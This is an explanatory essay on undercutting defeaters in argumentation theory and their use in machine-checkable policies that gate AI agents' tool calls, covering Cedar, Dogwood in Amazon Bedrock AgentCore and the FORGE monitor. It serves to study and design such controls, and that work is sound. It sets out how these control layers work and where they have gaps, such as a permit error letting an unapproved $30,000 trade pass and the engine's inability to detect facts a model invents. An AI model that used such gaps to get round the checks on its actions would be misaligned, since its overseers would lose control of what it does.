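# Undercutting defeaters in machine-checkable policies on AI actions

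## What an undercutting defeater is, and how a policy decides on an AI's action

An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that a piece of evidence does not support the conclusion someone draws from it. It leaves open whether the conclusion is true, whereas a rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. The American philosopher John Pollock drew this distinction in the 1970s, in a theory of how evidence can make a belief reasonable without proving it. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law have since built the distinction into formal models of argument.

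The distinction also bears on the newer problem of controlling what AI agents do. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it send messages, change records or pay out money. Companies that deploy agents often write a policy, which is a set of rules in a formal language, and a program outside the model computes from it whether a proposed action may run. Agents offer evidence for their proposals, and that evidence can fail in either of Pollock's ways. A rule that forbids an action is a natural way to express a rebutting defeater. It is less obvious how a policy should express that a piece of evidence no longer counts, or whether it needs to.

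### How a policy engine works

A policy engine is a program that evaluates the policy and stands between the agent and its tools. To act, the agent's model produces a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, such as "issue refund, order 5512, $180". The software around the model holds this request and passes it to the engine, along with who the agent is acting for, what the order records contain, and what evidence the agent offers. The engine applies the rules and returns a verdict, normally "allow" or "deny". The tool runs if the verdict is "allow". A "deny" blocks it, and the agent can then look for more evidence or hand the case to a person.

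This has some advantages over instructing the model to be careful. The engine always returns the same verdict for the same request and facts. A customer who talks the model into a refund hasn't changed the rules the engine applies. And because the rules are written in a formal language, people can sometimes prove that a policy has a certain property for all possible requests, for example that a new version allows nothing the old one didn't.

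The engine works with statements such as "the photo shows damage". It cannot look at photos or read letters itself, so these statements have to come from the agent, an image classifier or a database. The engine's rules connect them to "the refund is allowed", but that connection is rarely a proof. A photo of a broken lamp is good evidence that a customer received a broken lamp, but the photo could be old or show a different lamp. The step from evidence to conclusion is a defeasible inference, which means that it is reasonable to make but new information can give us reason to withdraw it.

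### Pollock's definitions

In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock traces the word "defeasible" to H. L. A. Hart's 1948 work on the philosophy of law. AI researchers rediscovered the idea in the early 1980s, without knowing the philosophical literature, and called it nonmonotonic logic. In a nonmonotonic logic, adding a premise can remove a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary deductive logic.

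*Justification and Defeat* (Pollock, 1994) divides reasons into two kinds. Conclusive reasons logically entail their conclusions. Prima facie reasons only create a presumption in favour of their conclusions, which something else can defeat. Suppose P is a prima facie reason for Q. Then R is a rebutting defeater if R is a reason for denying Q.

Pollock's example of the other kind, an undercutting defeater, starts with an object that looks red. Its looking red is a prima facie reason to believe that it is red. Suppose the observer then learns that the object is lit by red lights, which can make things look red when they are not. It is no longer reasonable to infer that the object is red, but the observer has no reason to think it is some other colour, since a red object would also look red under those lights. Learning about the lights gives the observer a reason to doubt what Pollock calls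 "the connection" between looking red and being red. If P is the reason and Q is the conclusion, Pollock writes the failure of this connection as P ⊗ Q, short for "it is false that P wouldn't be true unless Q were true". A reason to believe P ⊗ Q is an undercutting defeater.

Later writers mostly work from a paper of 1987, which Pollock also called "Defeasible Reasoning". Moretti and Piazza, in *Defeaters in current epistemology*, restate its general definition, which covers both kinds of defeater. D defeats the support that E gives to P when two conditions hold:

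- E is a reason to believe P.
- E and D together are not a reason to believe P.

The 1987 paper defines an undercutting defeater first with the wording about "unless" and then more simply, as a reason to believe that, as things stand, true premises don't guarantee a true conclusion. The philosopher Scott Sturgeon, who quotes both, points out that they are not equivalent. That is a fair complaint about the definition, but the simpler wording is the usable one for writing rules.

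Rebutting defeat works in both directions, while undercutting defeat works in only one. If one witness reports rain and another reports sunshine, each report is a reason against the other's conclusion. In the case of the red lights, the claim about the lights undercuts the inference from how the object looks to what color it is, but the object's look is no reason to doubt the claim about the lights.

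Whether a fact rebuts or undercuts an argument depends on the argument's conclusion. Pollock treats the discovery of a black swan as a rebutting defeater for "all swans are white", since the two cannot both be true. Prakken (2025) gives a similar-looking case of undercutting in *Computational Argumentation*. Someone has seen a hundred black ravens and infers that raven 101 is black. Then a white raven, number 102, turns up. It undercuts the inference because it weakens the step from the sample to the next bird without contradicting the conclusion about raven 101.

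The general definition has at least one known gap. Moretti and Piazza report Jake Chandler's objection that it excludes "justifying defeaters", which are facts that destroy the old reason for a belief while supplying a new one. Because the evidence and the defeater together still support the belief, the second condition fails, and the fact does not count as a defeater under the definition. Such cases matter for a policy because the justification for the verdict changes even though the verdict stays the same.

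### A refund for a broken lamp

A customer service case can have the same structure as the red-light case. A customer of an online shop writes that a lamp arrived broken and attaches a photo of its cracked base. The shop's AI agent proposes to refund the $180 price. A rule in the shop's policy allows a refund when a photo shows damage. The photo and the inference from it to "the refund is allowed" together make up one ground for the action.

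But the photo's metadata, which the camera stores in the image file, give the date 9 March, and according to the shop's delivery log the lamp reached the customer on 14 March. A photo taken five days before delivery cannot show the lamp's condition on arrival, and it may show somebody else's lamp. The date is an undercutting defeater because it undermines the photo as evidence but is not a reason to think that the lamp arrived whole. A record that the shop had already refunded the order would be a rebutting defeater, because it would be a reason to think that the refund is not allowed, however good the photo is.

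Four versions of the case test how well a policy copes with undercutting.

1. The photo is the only ground, and its date undercuts it. The policy should not allow the refund. Nor should it treat the customer as someone who is owed nothing, because nobody has established that.
2. The date undercuts the photo, but a manager has approved the refund after inspecting the returned lamp. The policy should allow the refund on the strength of the approval.
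3. The date undercuts the photo, and then it emerges that the camera's clock had reset itself after a battery change, so that its dates mean nothing. The undercutter is now itself undercut. The policy should allow the refund on the strength of the photo.
4. The courier keeps a log as well as the shop, and each log contains an entry reporting that someone tampered with the other. The argument from the photo's date needs the delivery date in the shop's log. There is no further evidence about which log to trust.

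In the second situation the approval counts as a separate ground because the manager inspected the lamp itself. If the manager had only looked at the same photo, the date would undercut the approval as well, and there would be no ground left.

Simple policies give the wrong verdict in at least one of these situations. Suppose a policy forbids any refund where the photo predates delivery, and a prohibition overrides every permission. This policy gets the first situation right but the second wrong, because the prohibition overrides the manager's approval as well as the permission based on the photo. A policy that ignores the date gets the second situation right and the first wrong. The third situation tests reinstatement, which is the return of a conclusion when the defeater against it is itself defeated. The right verdict in the fourth is less obvious, and a theory helps in finding it.

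### Working out which arguments stand

Most of the field uses a theory from a 1995 paper by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. The theory represents only which arguments attack which. An argumentation framework is a pair (A, C), where A is a set of arguments and C is a set of ordered pairs of arguments in A. If (X, Y) is in C, then X attacks Y.

Prakken shows that the rule "an argument stands if and only if none of its attackers stands" is not enough to decide which arguments to accept. Take two arguments that attack each other: Nixon was a pacifist, because he was a Quaker, and Nixon was not a pacifist, because he was a Republican. The rule is satisfied if either argument stands and the other falls.

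Dung's solution uses the notion of defence. A set S of arguments defends an argument X if S contains an attacker of every argument that attacks X. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. The grounded extension is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S. When the framework is finite, it can be found by starting from the empty set and applying F until nothing changes:

- F⁰ = ∅
- Fⁱ⁺¹ = F(Fⁱ)

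The first round collects the arguments that nothing attacks. The second adds the arguments that those defend, and so on. The set can only grow, because it still defends the same arguments after others are added to it.

The third refund situation has three arguments:

- P: the photo shows damage, so the refund is allowed.
- D: the metadata give 9 March and delivery was on 14 March, so the photo does not support the refund.
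- C: the camera's clock had reset, so the metadata do not support any claim about when the customer took the photo.

D attacks P, and C attacks D. Nothing attacks C, so F¹ = {C}. In the next round, C defends P by attacking D, P's only attacker, so F² = {C, P}. A further round adds nothing, because no argument attacks C to defend D. The grounded extension is {C, P}, which contains an argument for the refund, so a policy that follows it allows the refund.

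In the first situation, without C, the extension is {D} and no argument for the refund survives. In the second, the manager's approval is an argument M that nothing attacks, so the extension is {D, M}. The refund goes ahead even though the photo no longer supports it. This fits Pollock's principle that a conclusion stands if at least one undefeated argument supports it.

The fourth situation keeps P and D, and adds an argument from each log:

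- S: the shop's log contains a report of tampering with the courier's log, so the courier's log supports nothing.
- K: the courier's log contains a report of tampering with the shop's log, so the shop's log supports nothing.

S and K attack each other. K also attacks D, because D takes its delivery date from the shop's log, and D attacks P as before. Every argument now has an attacker, so F¹ is empty and the procedure stops. The grounded extension is therefore empty, and the policy does not allow the refund.

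Other answers are possible, because the set {K, P} defends both of its members, and so does {S, D}. A reasoner could consistently trust the courier's log and allow the refund, or trust the shop's log and refuse it. Pollock called reasoners who settle ties by picking a side "credulous", and thought they were wrong about what to believe. He granted in his 1994 paper that it is fine to pick at random between two equally good picnic sites. But a doctor with equal evidence for two diseases should not treat one at random, because the wrong treatment might do more harm than none. Pollock thought that the theory of what to believe should record the tie, and that what to do about it is a separate decision.

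This seems right for policies when waiting does little harm, as when $180 is withheld for a day while a person checks the logs. But if an agent proposes to shut down an overheating machine, refusing to act on a tie might be the dangerous option. An engine that returns only "allow" or "deny" doesn't show whether a ground has failed or is in dispute. Pollock distinguishes these cases as outright defeat and provisional defeat. In the third situation, the clock defeats D outright, so D no longer affects whether the photo counts. In the fourth, D is only provisionally defeated and still keeps the photo from counting.

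### Attacking a rule by its name

Dung's framework takes the attacks as given, so something else has to supply them. A common choice is ASPIC+, which builds arguments from premises and rules. Its rules are either strict, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, or defeasible, meaning that they allow exceptions. This section follows the version developed in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (Modgil and Prakken, 2018). More recently, *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) applies ASPIC+ to home robots that have to weigh the interests of several people.

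What makes undercutting possible in ASPIC+ is a function that gives each defeasible rule a name in the same language as the facts. Since the name is an ordinary statement, another rule can have its negation as a conclusion. The refund case needs four rules:

- r1: the photo shows damage ⇒ the refund is allowed
- r2: the metadata give 9 March ⇒ the customer took the photo on 9 March
- r3: the customer took the photo on 9 March, and delivery was on 14 March ⇒ not r1
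- r4: the camera's clock had reset ⇒ not r2

"Not r1" means that rule r1 does not apply in this case, not that the refund is not allowed. An argument that ends in "not r1" attacks every argument that uses r1, but not those that support the refund on other grounds, such as the manager's approval. The argument from the clock likewise attacks r2, an early step in the argument from the date, and that whole argument fails when the step does.

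ASPIC+ has two other forms of attack. A rebutting attack has a conclusion that contradicts the conclusion of a defeasible rule, as when the order records support "the refund is not allowed". An undermining attack contradicts a premise. If a second look at the image shows that the crack is a reflection, then "the photo shows damage" is false and r1 has nothing to work on. With an undercutting attack the premise survives: the photo really does show a cracked lamp. (The vocabulary is a trap here. Some philosophers, among them Melis (2016), in *Undermining Defeat and Propositional Justification*, use "underminer" for what Pollock calls an undercutting defeater, while in ASPIC+ undermining is the attack on a premise.)

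Pollock's reasoning program, OSCAR, separates premises from inferences in a similar way. According to its manual, *MANUAL Chapter 3*, a rebutting defeater can defeat a premise, but "no sense can be made of undercutting defeat for premises". OSCAR takes its premises as given, so an undercutting defeater has no inference to attack.

Priorities also affect the forms of attack differently. Policies often rank their rules, and in ASPIC+ a rebutting attack fails if the argument it targets is the stronger of the two, as do most attacks on premises. An undercutting attack succeeds whatever the ranking. Modgil and Prakken argue that an undercutter already expresses a preference for not drawing the inference, which a ranking that overruled it would contradict. In the shop's case, ranking photos above metadata in a table of evidence would not stop the date from undercutting the argument from the photo.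 Someone would have to attack the argument from the date itself, as the argument about the clock does, and the success of that attack may depend on priorities.

A policy could handle these exceptions without rule names. The shop could rewrite r1 to require damage in the photo and a date after delivery, so that the metadata would attack an ordinary premise, or it could add an "unless" clause to r1. Pollock notes in his 1994 paper that a prima facie reason with defeaters R₁ to Rₙ, as in his own account, corresponds closely to a rule of default logic, an older nonmonotonic system, that infers Q from P as long as none of R₁ to Rₙ is shown to be true. The difficulty is knowing which exceptions to list, since, as Prakken observes, the rules people actually reason with rarely come with all their exceptions attached. If rules have names, someone can add r3 a year after r1 without changing r1. An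 "unless" clause would have to be edited, except when it refers to a general "exception" condition that later rules can fill in, and such a condition is very like a rule name.

### Sturgeon's objection and Casullo's reply

Pollock's account leaves out what the reasoner thinks the belief rests on. In *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar*, Sturgeon argues that this is a mistake. His main example is a person who believes that she judges milk by taste alone, though her verdicts, like most people's, depend more on smell. She tries some milk and concludes that it is fine. Then someone she trusts tells her that her nose is blocked and that she is having random hallucinations of smell. By Pollock's definition, this should undercut her belief, because it is a reason to think that her experience does not guarantee that the milk is fine. But she does not think that smell had anything to do with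 her conclusion, and Sturgeon holds that she can rationally keep believing it on the same basis as before.

Sturgeon concludes that a belief is undercut when the person holding it believes that a source is untrustworthy on some question and also has a "higher-order commitment", the view that their own belief rests on that source. Without this commitment, the belief is not undercut. Rebutting defeaters require no such commitment, so on this view the two kinds work in fundamentally different ways. Melis defends a related position and extends it from sources to processes. The commitment can then be that the belief came from a certain procedure, and the defeater suggests that something went wrong in that procedure.

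The burglar in Sturgeon's title comes from an unpublished thought experiment by Dorothy Edgington, meant to show that people form these commitments all the time. A burglar plans to look at a house and break in only if there is no alarm. Before looking, the burglar thinks that a break-in is likely if there is no alarm and unlikely if there is one. After seeming to see an alarm, the burglar should no longer expect the break-in to depend on whether the alarm is really there, because the alarm could affect the decision only through what the burglar saw, and the burglar has already looked. To make this adjustment, the burglar must recognize that the new belief about the alarm came from looking.

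In *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, Casullo (2018) rejects the charge that Pollock's account fails, Sturgeon's replacement for it, and the claim that the two kinds of defeat work differently. Moretti and Piazza report that Casullo would amend Sturgeon's condition to ask whether the person has some reason to believe that the belief rests on the source, regardless of whether the person actually believes it does.

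Casullo argues against the difference Sturgeon draws between rebutting and undercutting defeaters. Suppose one source supports P and another supports not-P to exactly the same degree. Either the second defeats the first by itself, or it does so only if the person also believes that the two are equally strong. Sturgeon has to say that it does so by itself, since on his view rebutting defeaters need no help. But then, Casullo argues, there is no reason to require a further belief for undercutting. If rebutting did require a belief about strengths, both kinds would require a further belief, and the contrast would disappear in that case too.

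McGrath (2021), in *Undercutting Defeat*, agrees with part of each side, and this position seems the most plausible of the three. McGrath accepts Sturgeon's verdict on the milk taster, but only for beliefs that come straight from experience. For beliefs that come from inference, McGrath agrees with Pollock. A pollster might find that 87% of a sample of Texans say they will vote Republican, infer that roughly 87% of Texans will do so, and then learn that the respondents chose their answers by flipping coins. The inference is then no longer appropriate, whether or not the pollster has any view about where the belief came from. Even a pollster who wrongly thought the belief rested on other evidence would still be, in McGrath's words, "on the hook, epistemically, for the basis you have".

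### What a policy has to record

An agent usually argues for an action from statements and rules, so its reasoning is more like the pollster's than the taster's. But even on Pollock's account, an undercutting defeater attacks a particular inference, so an engine can apply one only if the system has recorded which inference produced the conclusion. Suppose the engine receives the refund request with a single field, "refund justified: yes", filled in by the agent. If the date on the photo turns out to be wrong, no rule can determine whether the "yes" rested on the photo, the manager's approval or both. Refusing every such request gives the wrong result in the second refund situation, and disregarding the date gives the wrong result in the first.

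One way to keep that record is to have the engine derive the conclusion from the evidence, as rules r1 to r4 do, so that each derivation shows the rule and the facts behind it. The other way is to track provenance, which means recording which earlier messages, documents and tool results may have influenced the request. Provenance is weaker information, because the photo may have been among the agent's inputs and made no difference. Its presence there still gives some reason to believe that the request rests on it, which is roughly what Casullo's amended condition requires.

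The agent's own account of its reasons is weaker still because, like the milk taster, an agent can be mistaken about them. It might cite the manager's approval when the photo led it to propose the refund. Doubts about the photo would then count against the proposal on McGrath's view, but not on Sturgeon's if we take the cited basis as what the agent believes about its reasons. This disagreement does not matter for an engine that derives the conclusion itself, because the approval, if genuine and independent of the photo, is sufficient ground for the refund whatever led the agent to propose it.

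## Permit and forbid rules: Cedar and Dogwood in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a policy engine as part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running AI agents. The engine became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). An agent on the platform reaches its tools through a gateway, where the engine checks each call against the customer's policy.

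Companies write these policies in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS designed for authorization (deciding who may do what in a software system). Cedar has two kinds of rule, "permit" and "forbid", and one fixed way of combining them. It has no equivalent of the rule names in ASPIC+, so an undercutting defeater has to be written as either a forbid rule or a condition inside a permit rule.

### How Cedar decides

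*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) sets out the algorithm. Cedar evaluates the rules relevant to a request and collects those whose conditions are true. It returns "allow" if these include at least one permit and no forbid, and "deny" otherwise. A request that no permit covers is therefore denied, and a single forbid overrides any number of permits.

Since one permit is enough, each permit works as a separate ground for the action. A forbid works as a rebutting defeater that overrides every permit. Cedar also returns a list of the rules that determined the decision, which are the matching permits for "allow" and the matching forbids for "deny". If a request is denied because no permit matched, the list is empty. Software around the engine can use this to tell a customer "we have no good evidence yet" instead of "you may not have a refund". But an empty list doesn't show whether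 a ground failed or never existed.

A rule starts with its scope, which limits it to certain principals (the users making requests), actions and resources. Conditions follow in "when" and "unless" clauses. Cedar negates the condition in each "unless" clause, then joins the scope and all the conditions with "and" into one true-or-false expression. So "unless the photo predates delivery" means the same as "when the photo does not predate delivery".

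A rule can use the principal, the action, the resource and the context, which is Cedar's term for a record of further facts about the request. It can also use attributes and group memberships that the application supplies. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* separates two sources of data in AgentCore. Facts about the user, such as a customer tier, can come from the user's login token, which the model cannot alter, while the tool's inputs come from the model.

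One of AWS's example policies forbids a refund more than 90 days after the order date, which it reads from the tool's inputs. The engine applies the limit correctly to whatever date the model enters, but Cedar by itself cannot detect a date or a manager's approval that the model made up.

### The refund as a forbid rule and as an "unless" clause

Suppose that the shop's refund tool takes the relevant facts as inputs, and that they are accurate. The shop could write its policy like this:

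```
// Photo permit
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"IssueRefund", resource)
when { context.input.photoShowsDamage };

// Approval permit
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"IssueRefund", resource)
when { context.input.managerApproved };

// Date forbid
forbid (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"IssueRefund", resource)
when { context.input.photoDate < context.input.deliveryDate };
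```

This policy correctly denies the refund when the misdated photo is the only ground. But the date forbid overrides both permits, so the policy also denies the refund that the manager approved after inspecting the lamp.

The forbid rule on the photo's date has the same form as AWS's 90-day rule. That form suits the 90-day rule because an expired deadline is a reason to refuse the refund, however good the evidence is. But the photo's date is only a reason to disregard the photo, and a forbid rule makes it a reason to refuse the refund.

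To avoid this, the shop can delete the date forbid and put the date into the photo permit:

```
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"IssueRefund", resource)
when   { context.input.photoShowsDamage }
unless { context.input.photoDate < context.input.deliveryDate };
```

Now an early date stops only this permit from matching. If there is an approval, the approval permit still matches and the refund goes ahead. Otherwise, no permit matches and the engine denies the refund by default.

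The difference is easy to see in symbols. Let p mean that the photo shows damage, m that the manager approved, and d that the photo's date is before delivery. The two policies allow a refund under these conditions:

- date in a forbid rule: (p ∨ m) ∧ ¬d
- date in an "unless" clause: (p ∧ ¬d) ∨ m

A missing date affects the two versions differently. If the image has no date, the comparison with the delivery date produces an error, and Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error. An error in the forbid rule therefore leaves the photo permit in effect, while an error in the "unless" clause disables the permit. Pollock's account supports accepting the photo, because a missing date is not by itself a reason to distrust it. A shop worried about customers removing dates from their images might prefer the stricter result. Cedar's validator, which checks rules before use, requires a rule to test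 whether an optional date field exists before using it, so the author has to choose between the two results.

### Ten permits and a faulty clock

The camera's clock requires an exception to the exception. The author can write it inside the "unless" clause:

```
unless {
  context.input.photoDate < context.input.deliveryDate &&
  !context.input.cameraClockReset
};
```

If c means that the clock had reset, the policy now allows a refund when (p ∧ ¬(d ∧ ¬c)) ∨ m. If the clock had reset, the exception is false and the photo counts again. This is reinstatement, and a policy author can nest further exceptions in the same way.

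Cedar can give the right verdict even when the shop's log and the courier's log each contain a report that the other was tampered with. The photo's date should stop counting as evidence only if the courier's log contains such a report and the shop's log does not. An author can write that condition, and when both reports are present the engine denies the refund, as the grounded extension requires. But the author has to work out the result of the tie in advance. A Cedar rule tests facts and cannot test whether another rule has succeeded, so the engine has no mutual attack to resolve.

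This approach requires repeating each exception in every permit it affects. Suppose ten permits rely on photos, for actions such as refunds, replacements and store credit, each with its own limits. Adding the date exception takes ten edits, and adding the clock takes ten more. If a colleague later writes an eleventh permit and forgets the exception, the shop pays out on bad photos.

A forbid rule would need only one addition for the date and one edit for the clock. It could also respect the manager's approval with the clause "unless the clock had reset or a manager approved". That version allows exactly the same refunds as the nested exception in the photo permit. However, the forbid rule must then list every ground for a refund that doesn't depend on photos, and someone must extend the list whenever the shop adds another. A gap in that list blocks a legitimate refund, whereas a photo permit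 without its exception allows an unjustified one. This is a reason to prefer the forbid rule for actions that are hard to undo.

With rule names alone, ten rules would still need ten undercutters. An intermediate conclusion would remove the repetition. If one rule led from the photo to "the item arrived damaged", and ten permits used that conclusion, a single undercutter against that one rule would be enough. Cedar has no intermediate conclusions, because its rules only permit or forbid.

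If the ten permits differ only in their actions, the policy author can write one permit that lists all ten actions and define the exception once. Cedar also has templates, which are rules with blanks to fill in, but Cutler and colleagues restrict the blanks to the principal and the resource, so ten permits with different conditions cannot share a template.

Eline (2024), in *Cedar Function Macros*, proposed a more general solution that would let policy authors name an expression and reuse it in any rule. Emina Torlak, a co-author of the Cedar paper, opposed it on the grounds that anyone reading a rule can now tell what it means and roughly how much computation it needs, and macros would hide both. In her example, four nested uses of a macro that doubles its input produce a structure of size 2⁴. She granted that macros would not prevent logical analysis. A May 2024 summary of the discussion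 recorded no consensus and suggested returning to the idea if ten use cases turned up. The proposal was still open in February 2026.

Some commenters on the proposal preferred to generate repetitive rules with a separate templating tool, which teams can already do. The template keeps the exception in one place and produces ten ordinary Cedar rules. Other engines instead reduce repetition within the policy itself. Cerbos, for example, lets policy authors define variables so they don't have to repeat conditions.

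### What a solver can prove about a policy

AWS keeps Cedar so limited because, as Cutler and colleagues argue, an expressive policy language may be slow to run, hard to prove safe and impossible to analyse precisely. AWS applies this argument to agents. Nobody can fully predict an agent's behaviour, but a company can still set firm limits on it if the policy is easier to reason about than the agent.

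The reasoning relies on an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. If none exist, the solver can report that the formula is unsatisfiable, which amounts to a proof. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) gives the example of a learning platform that permits users to take any computer science course at level 100. To check whether this policy denies everything, the compiler treats the course as an unknown, and the solver searches for one in the computer science category with level 100. It finds one, and the tool turns the result into a concrete request that the policy allows, for a course named "Lean 101".

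Cedar's restrictions make this reliable. For example, a category can contain other categories but not itself, even indirectly. A formula that stated this rule for all possible categories could leave the solver running without an answer, so Cedar's compiler states it only for the finite set of entities that the policies can reach. Torlak's tool then repairs the rest of the solver's answer, which in the example had made one category its own ancestor. Torlak proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that this method finds a counterexample whenever one exists and never reports a false one, provided that the solver is correct.

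The proofs cover five checks. Two determine whether a policy denies everything or allows everything. The other three determine whether one policy allows everything another does, whether two policies allow the same requests, and whether they have no allowed request in common. On eight sample applications, the median query took under 20 milliseconds to generate and under 40 to solve. In three of the eight, the tool found redundant rules or rules that others unintentionally covered. AWS runs a version of the checks in production.

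AWS publishes examples of problems the tool catches. In one, a permit lets gold customers have refunds under $100, but a forbid blocks gold and platinum customers from refunds under $500, so the permit never has any effect. In another, an "unless" clause excludes limited-edition products from bulk discounts, and an author narrows the clause to orders of more than 200 items. The tool reports that the new policy is more permissive, even though adding a condition looks stricter, because an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. Adding the camera's clock to the photo permit also makes that policy more permissive, as its author intends.

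The refund policy is a fair test of AWS's argument. An author who has put the date in a forbid rule can ask whether the whole policy allows everything that the approval permit allows by itself. The solver looks for a case where m is true and the policy still denies the refund:

m ∧ ¬((p ∨ m) ∧ ¬d), which simplifies to m ∧ d

This formula is satisfiable, and a counterexample would be an approved refund with a photo from 9 March and a delivery on 14 March. If the date is in an "unless" clause, the formula becomes m ∧ ¬((p ∧ ¬d) ∨ m). This is a contradiction, so the solver proves that the photo's date never blocks an approved refund.

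The analysis can also check the ten permits. The author writes a test policy that allows only the refunds the shop wants to prevent, which are those with an early photo date, a working clock and no approval. The solver then checks that the real policy allows none of them. If someone adds an eleventh permit and forgets the exception, the solver returns an example of a refund that the policy wrongly allows.

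AWS's argument holds up well here, provided someone asks the solver the right question. In the conflict AWS published, a forbid covers every request that a permit would allow. The date forbid blocks only some approved refunds, so a search for permits that never take effect would not find it. An author who has noticed that the date undercuts only the photo will know what to ask, but would probably have used an "unless" clause in the first place. A solver also cannot work out that camera clocks reset, because it can only prove things about the exceptions already in the policy.

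### Dogwood and the history of a session

Cedar evaluates one request at a time, so a rule cannot require that a manager approved a refund and has not since withdrawn the approval, unless another program checks this and puts the answer in the request. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language that adds such conditions to Cedar's rules. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a further addition, conditions on scores from outside classifiers, such as one that rates how likely a text is to contain an attack on the model.

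In AgentCore, the engine records events as an agent works: a request when it authorizes a tool call, a response when the call succeeds, and an error when the call fails or the policy denies it. A "temporal" condition searches these events. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives a pattern for an action that needs a confirmation which nothing has since invalidated. Adapted to the refund, it replaces the approval permit:

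```
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"IssueRefund", resource)
when temporal {
  !AgentCore::Action::"RevokeApproval"::response{
      eventResource: resource, input.orderId: context.input.orderId }
  since within 1h
  AgentCore::Action::"ApproveRefund"::response{
      eventResource: resource, input.orderId: context.input.orderId,
      output.approved: true }
};
```

The condition is true if the approval tool returned "approved" for this order within the past hour and nobody has revoked the approval since. A revocation is an undercutting defeater here because it stops the approval from counting without affecting the photo permit. An approval more than an hour old stops counting in the same way. The rule also fixes a weakness in plain Cedar by taking the approval from a tool's recorded output instead of relying on the model's assertion.

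If the manager revoked the wrong approval, this rule still requires a new one. To make the old approval valid again, a policy author could require an approval within the hour and require that any revocation be followed by a cancellation of that revocation or a fresh approval. That should take two temporal operators. AgentCore allows three in each policy, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*, which leaves little room for further layers.

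AgentCore also limits the history. It keeps a separate history for each session, a series of calls that the caller groups under one ID, and looks back at most 24 hours. If the approval is in one session and the revocation in another, the approval still counts in its own session. If a manager revokes the approval by phone, the history doesn't include the revocation. Each new session starts with an empty history. This doesn't weaken the rule above, because the approval disappears along with any revocation, but it would disable a separate rule that forbids refunds after a revocation. When a company adds or changes a temporal policy, AgentCore ends the open sessions, so a shop that adds an exception also loses the approvals its agents had collected.

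Timing can also matter. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* describes an AWS example in which transfers are capped at a total of $5,000 and three $2,000 transfers arrive before any has finished. A policy that adds up responses allows all three, while one that adds up requests blocks the third. Similarly, if a rule against refunds takes effect only after a revocation returns a response, a refund can go through while the revocation is still in progress.

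### What AWS gave up for temporal conditions

AWS made Dogwood a separate language because temporal conditions have drawbacks. InfoQ reports that the engine has to store events and that evaluation can take longer as the log grows. More importantly, Cedar's analysis tools do not support temporal conditions, so a company that uses these conditions can no longer formally analyze its policy set. Policies written only in Cedar can still be analyzed, and every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy.

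The loss may be only partial. Dogwood's interpreter turns each temporal condition into a field in Cedar's context, fills it in from the event history, and then runs Cedar to get a decision. In principle, an analyst could leave the field's value unknown and prove whatever holds whether it is true or false. This would show that an early photo date never blocks a refund with a valid approval, but not that a revocation makes the approval invalid.

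AgentCore runs Dogwood policies as a commercial service, but AWS says the open-source reference interpreter is for exploring and testing the language, not for authorization in production. Anyone who builds their own system needs trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and strict separation between customers' histories. AWS has since introduced a Dogwood Local Engine and an agent sandbox that uses Dogwood.

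AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) shows how much the missing analysis matters. The tutorial describes an agent that trades for a private bank. The bank's requirements include a recent market price before every trade, a $60,000 limit per session, and an advisor's approval for any trade over $25,000. The tutorial writes each requirement as its own permit for the trading tool, but any one permit is enough to allow a trade. A $30,000 trade without approval would therefore go through if the agent had looked up a price in the previous 30 seconds, although the tutorial lists that trade as denied. Another rule is meant to stop the agent from trading after 15 minutes without contact with the advisor, but as written, it permits trades only in that case.

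The mistake with the permits is the reverse of the one with the photo's date, which defeats only one ground but blocks all of them when put in a forbid rule. The advisor's approval is required for every large trade, but a permit wrongly makes it one ground among several. It belongs in the "unless" clause of a forbid rule on large trades. If these conditions concerned only the current request, Cedar's solver could find the unapproved $30,000 trade. For temporal conditions, policy writers have to rely on testing. AgentCore can run a temporal policy in a log-only mode, which records what the policy would have decided without enforcing it.

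## Tracking where evidence came from: the FORGE monitor

The conditions that Dogwood adds to Cedar cover which events occurred in a session and in what order, but not whether one event influenced another. If an agent reads a stranger's document and then proposes a payment, it matters whether the document prompted the proposal.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a research monitor that records possible influences as an agent works and lets a policy refer to them. FORGE's policies are in Datalog, a rule language from database research. Unlike a Cedar rule, a Datalog rule can derive an intermediate conclusion for other rules to use, so Datalog can express an undercutting defeater much more directly.

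### The event graph and the verdict

FORGE represents a session as a graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is an event, and an edge runs from one event to a later one that may depend on it. When the language model writes a message, FORGE adds an edge to it from every message in the history the model received, because any of them could have affected the output. A tool's result depends on the message that called the tool. FORGE follows the edges backwards from a proposed action to find everything that may have influenced it.

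This deliberately produces too many edges, since the model may have ignored some of what it received. The extra edges can lead to unnecessary refusals, but leaving out a real one would hide an influence from the policy.

For each proposed action, the policy engine receives the part of the graph that leads to it, along with the usual facts about the request. The engine then derives everything that follows from the rules. If "Deny" follows, FORGE blocks the action and sends the agent an explanation. If "Allow" follows and "Deny" does not, the action runs. If neither follows, FORGE applies a default. As in Cedar, one prohibition overrides any number of permissions.

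Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action never runs if the policy denies it, provided that two assumptions hold. "Complete mediation" means that FORGE intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect, and "faithful observation" means that the facts FORGE gives the engine are accurate.

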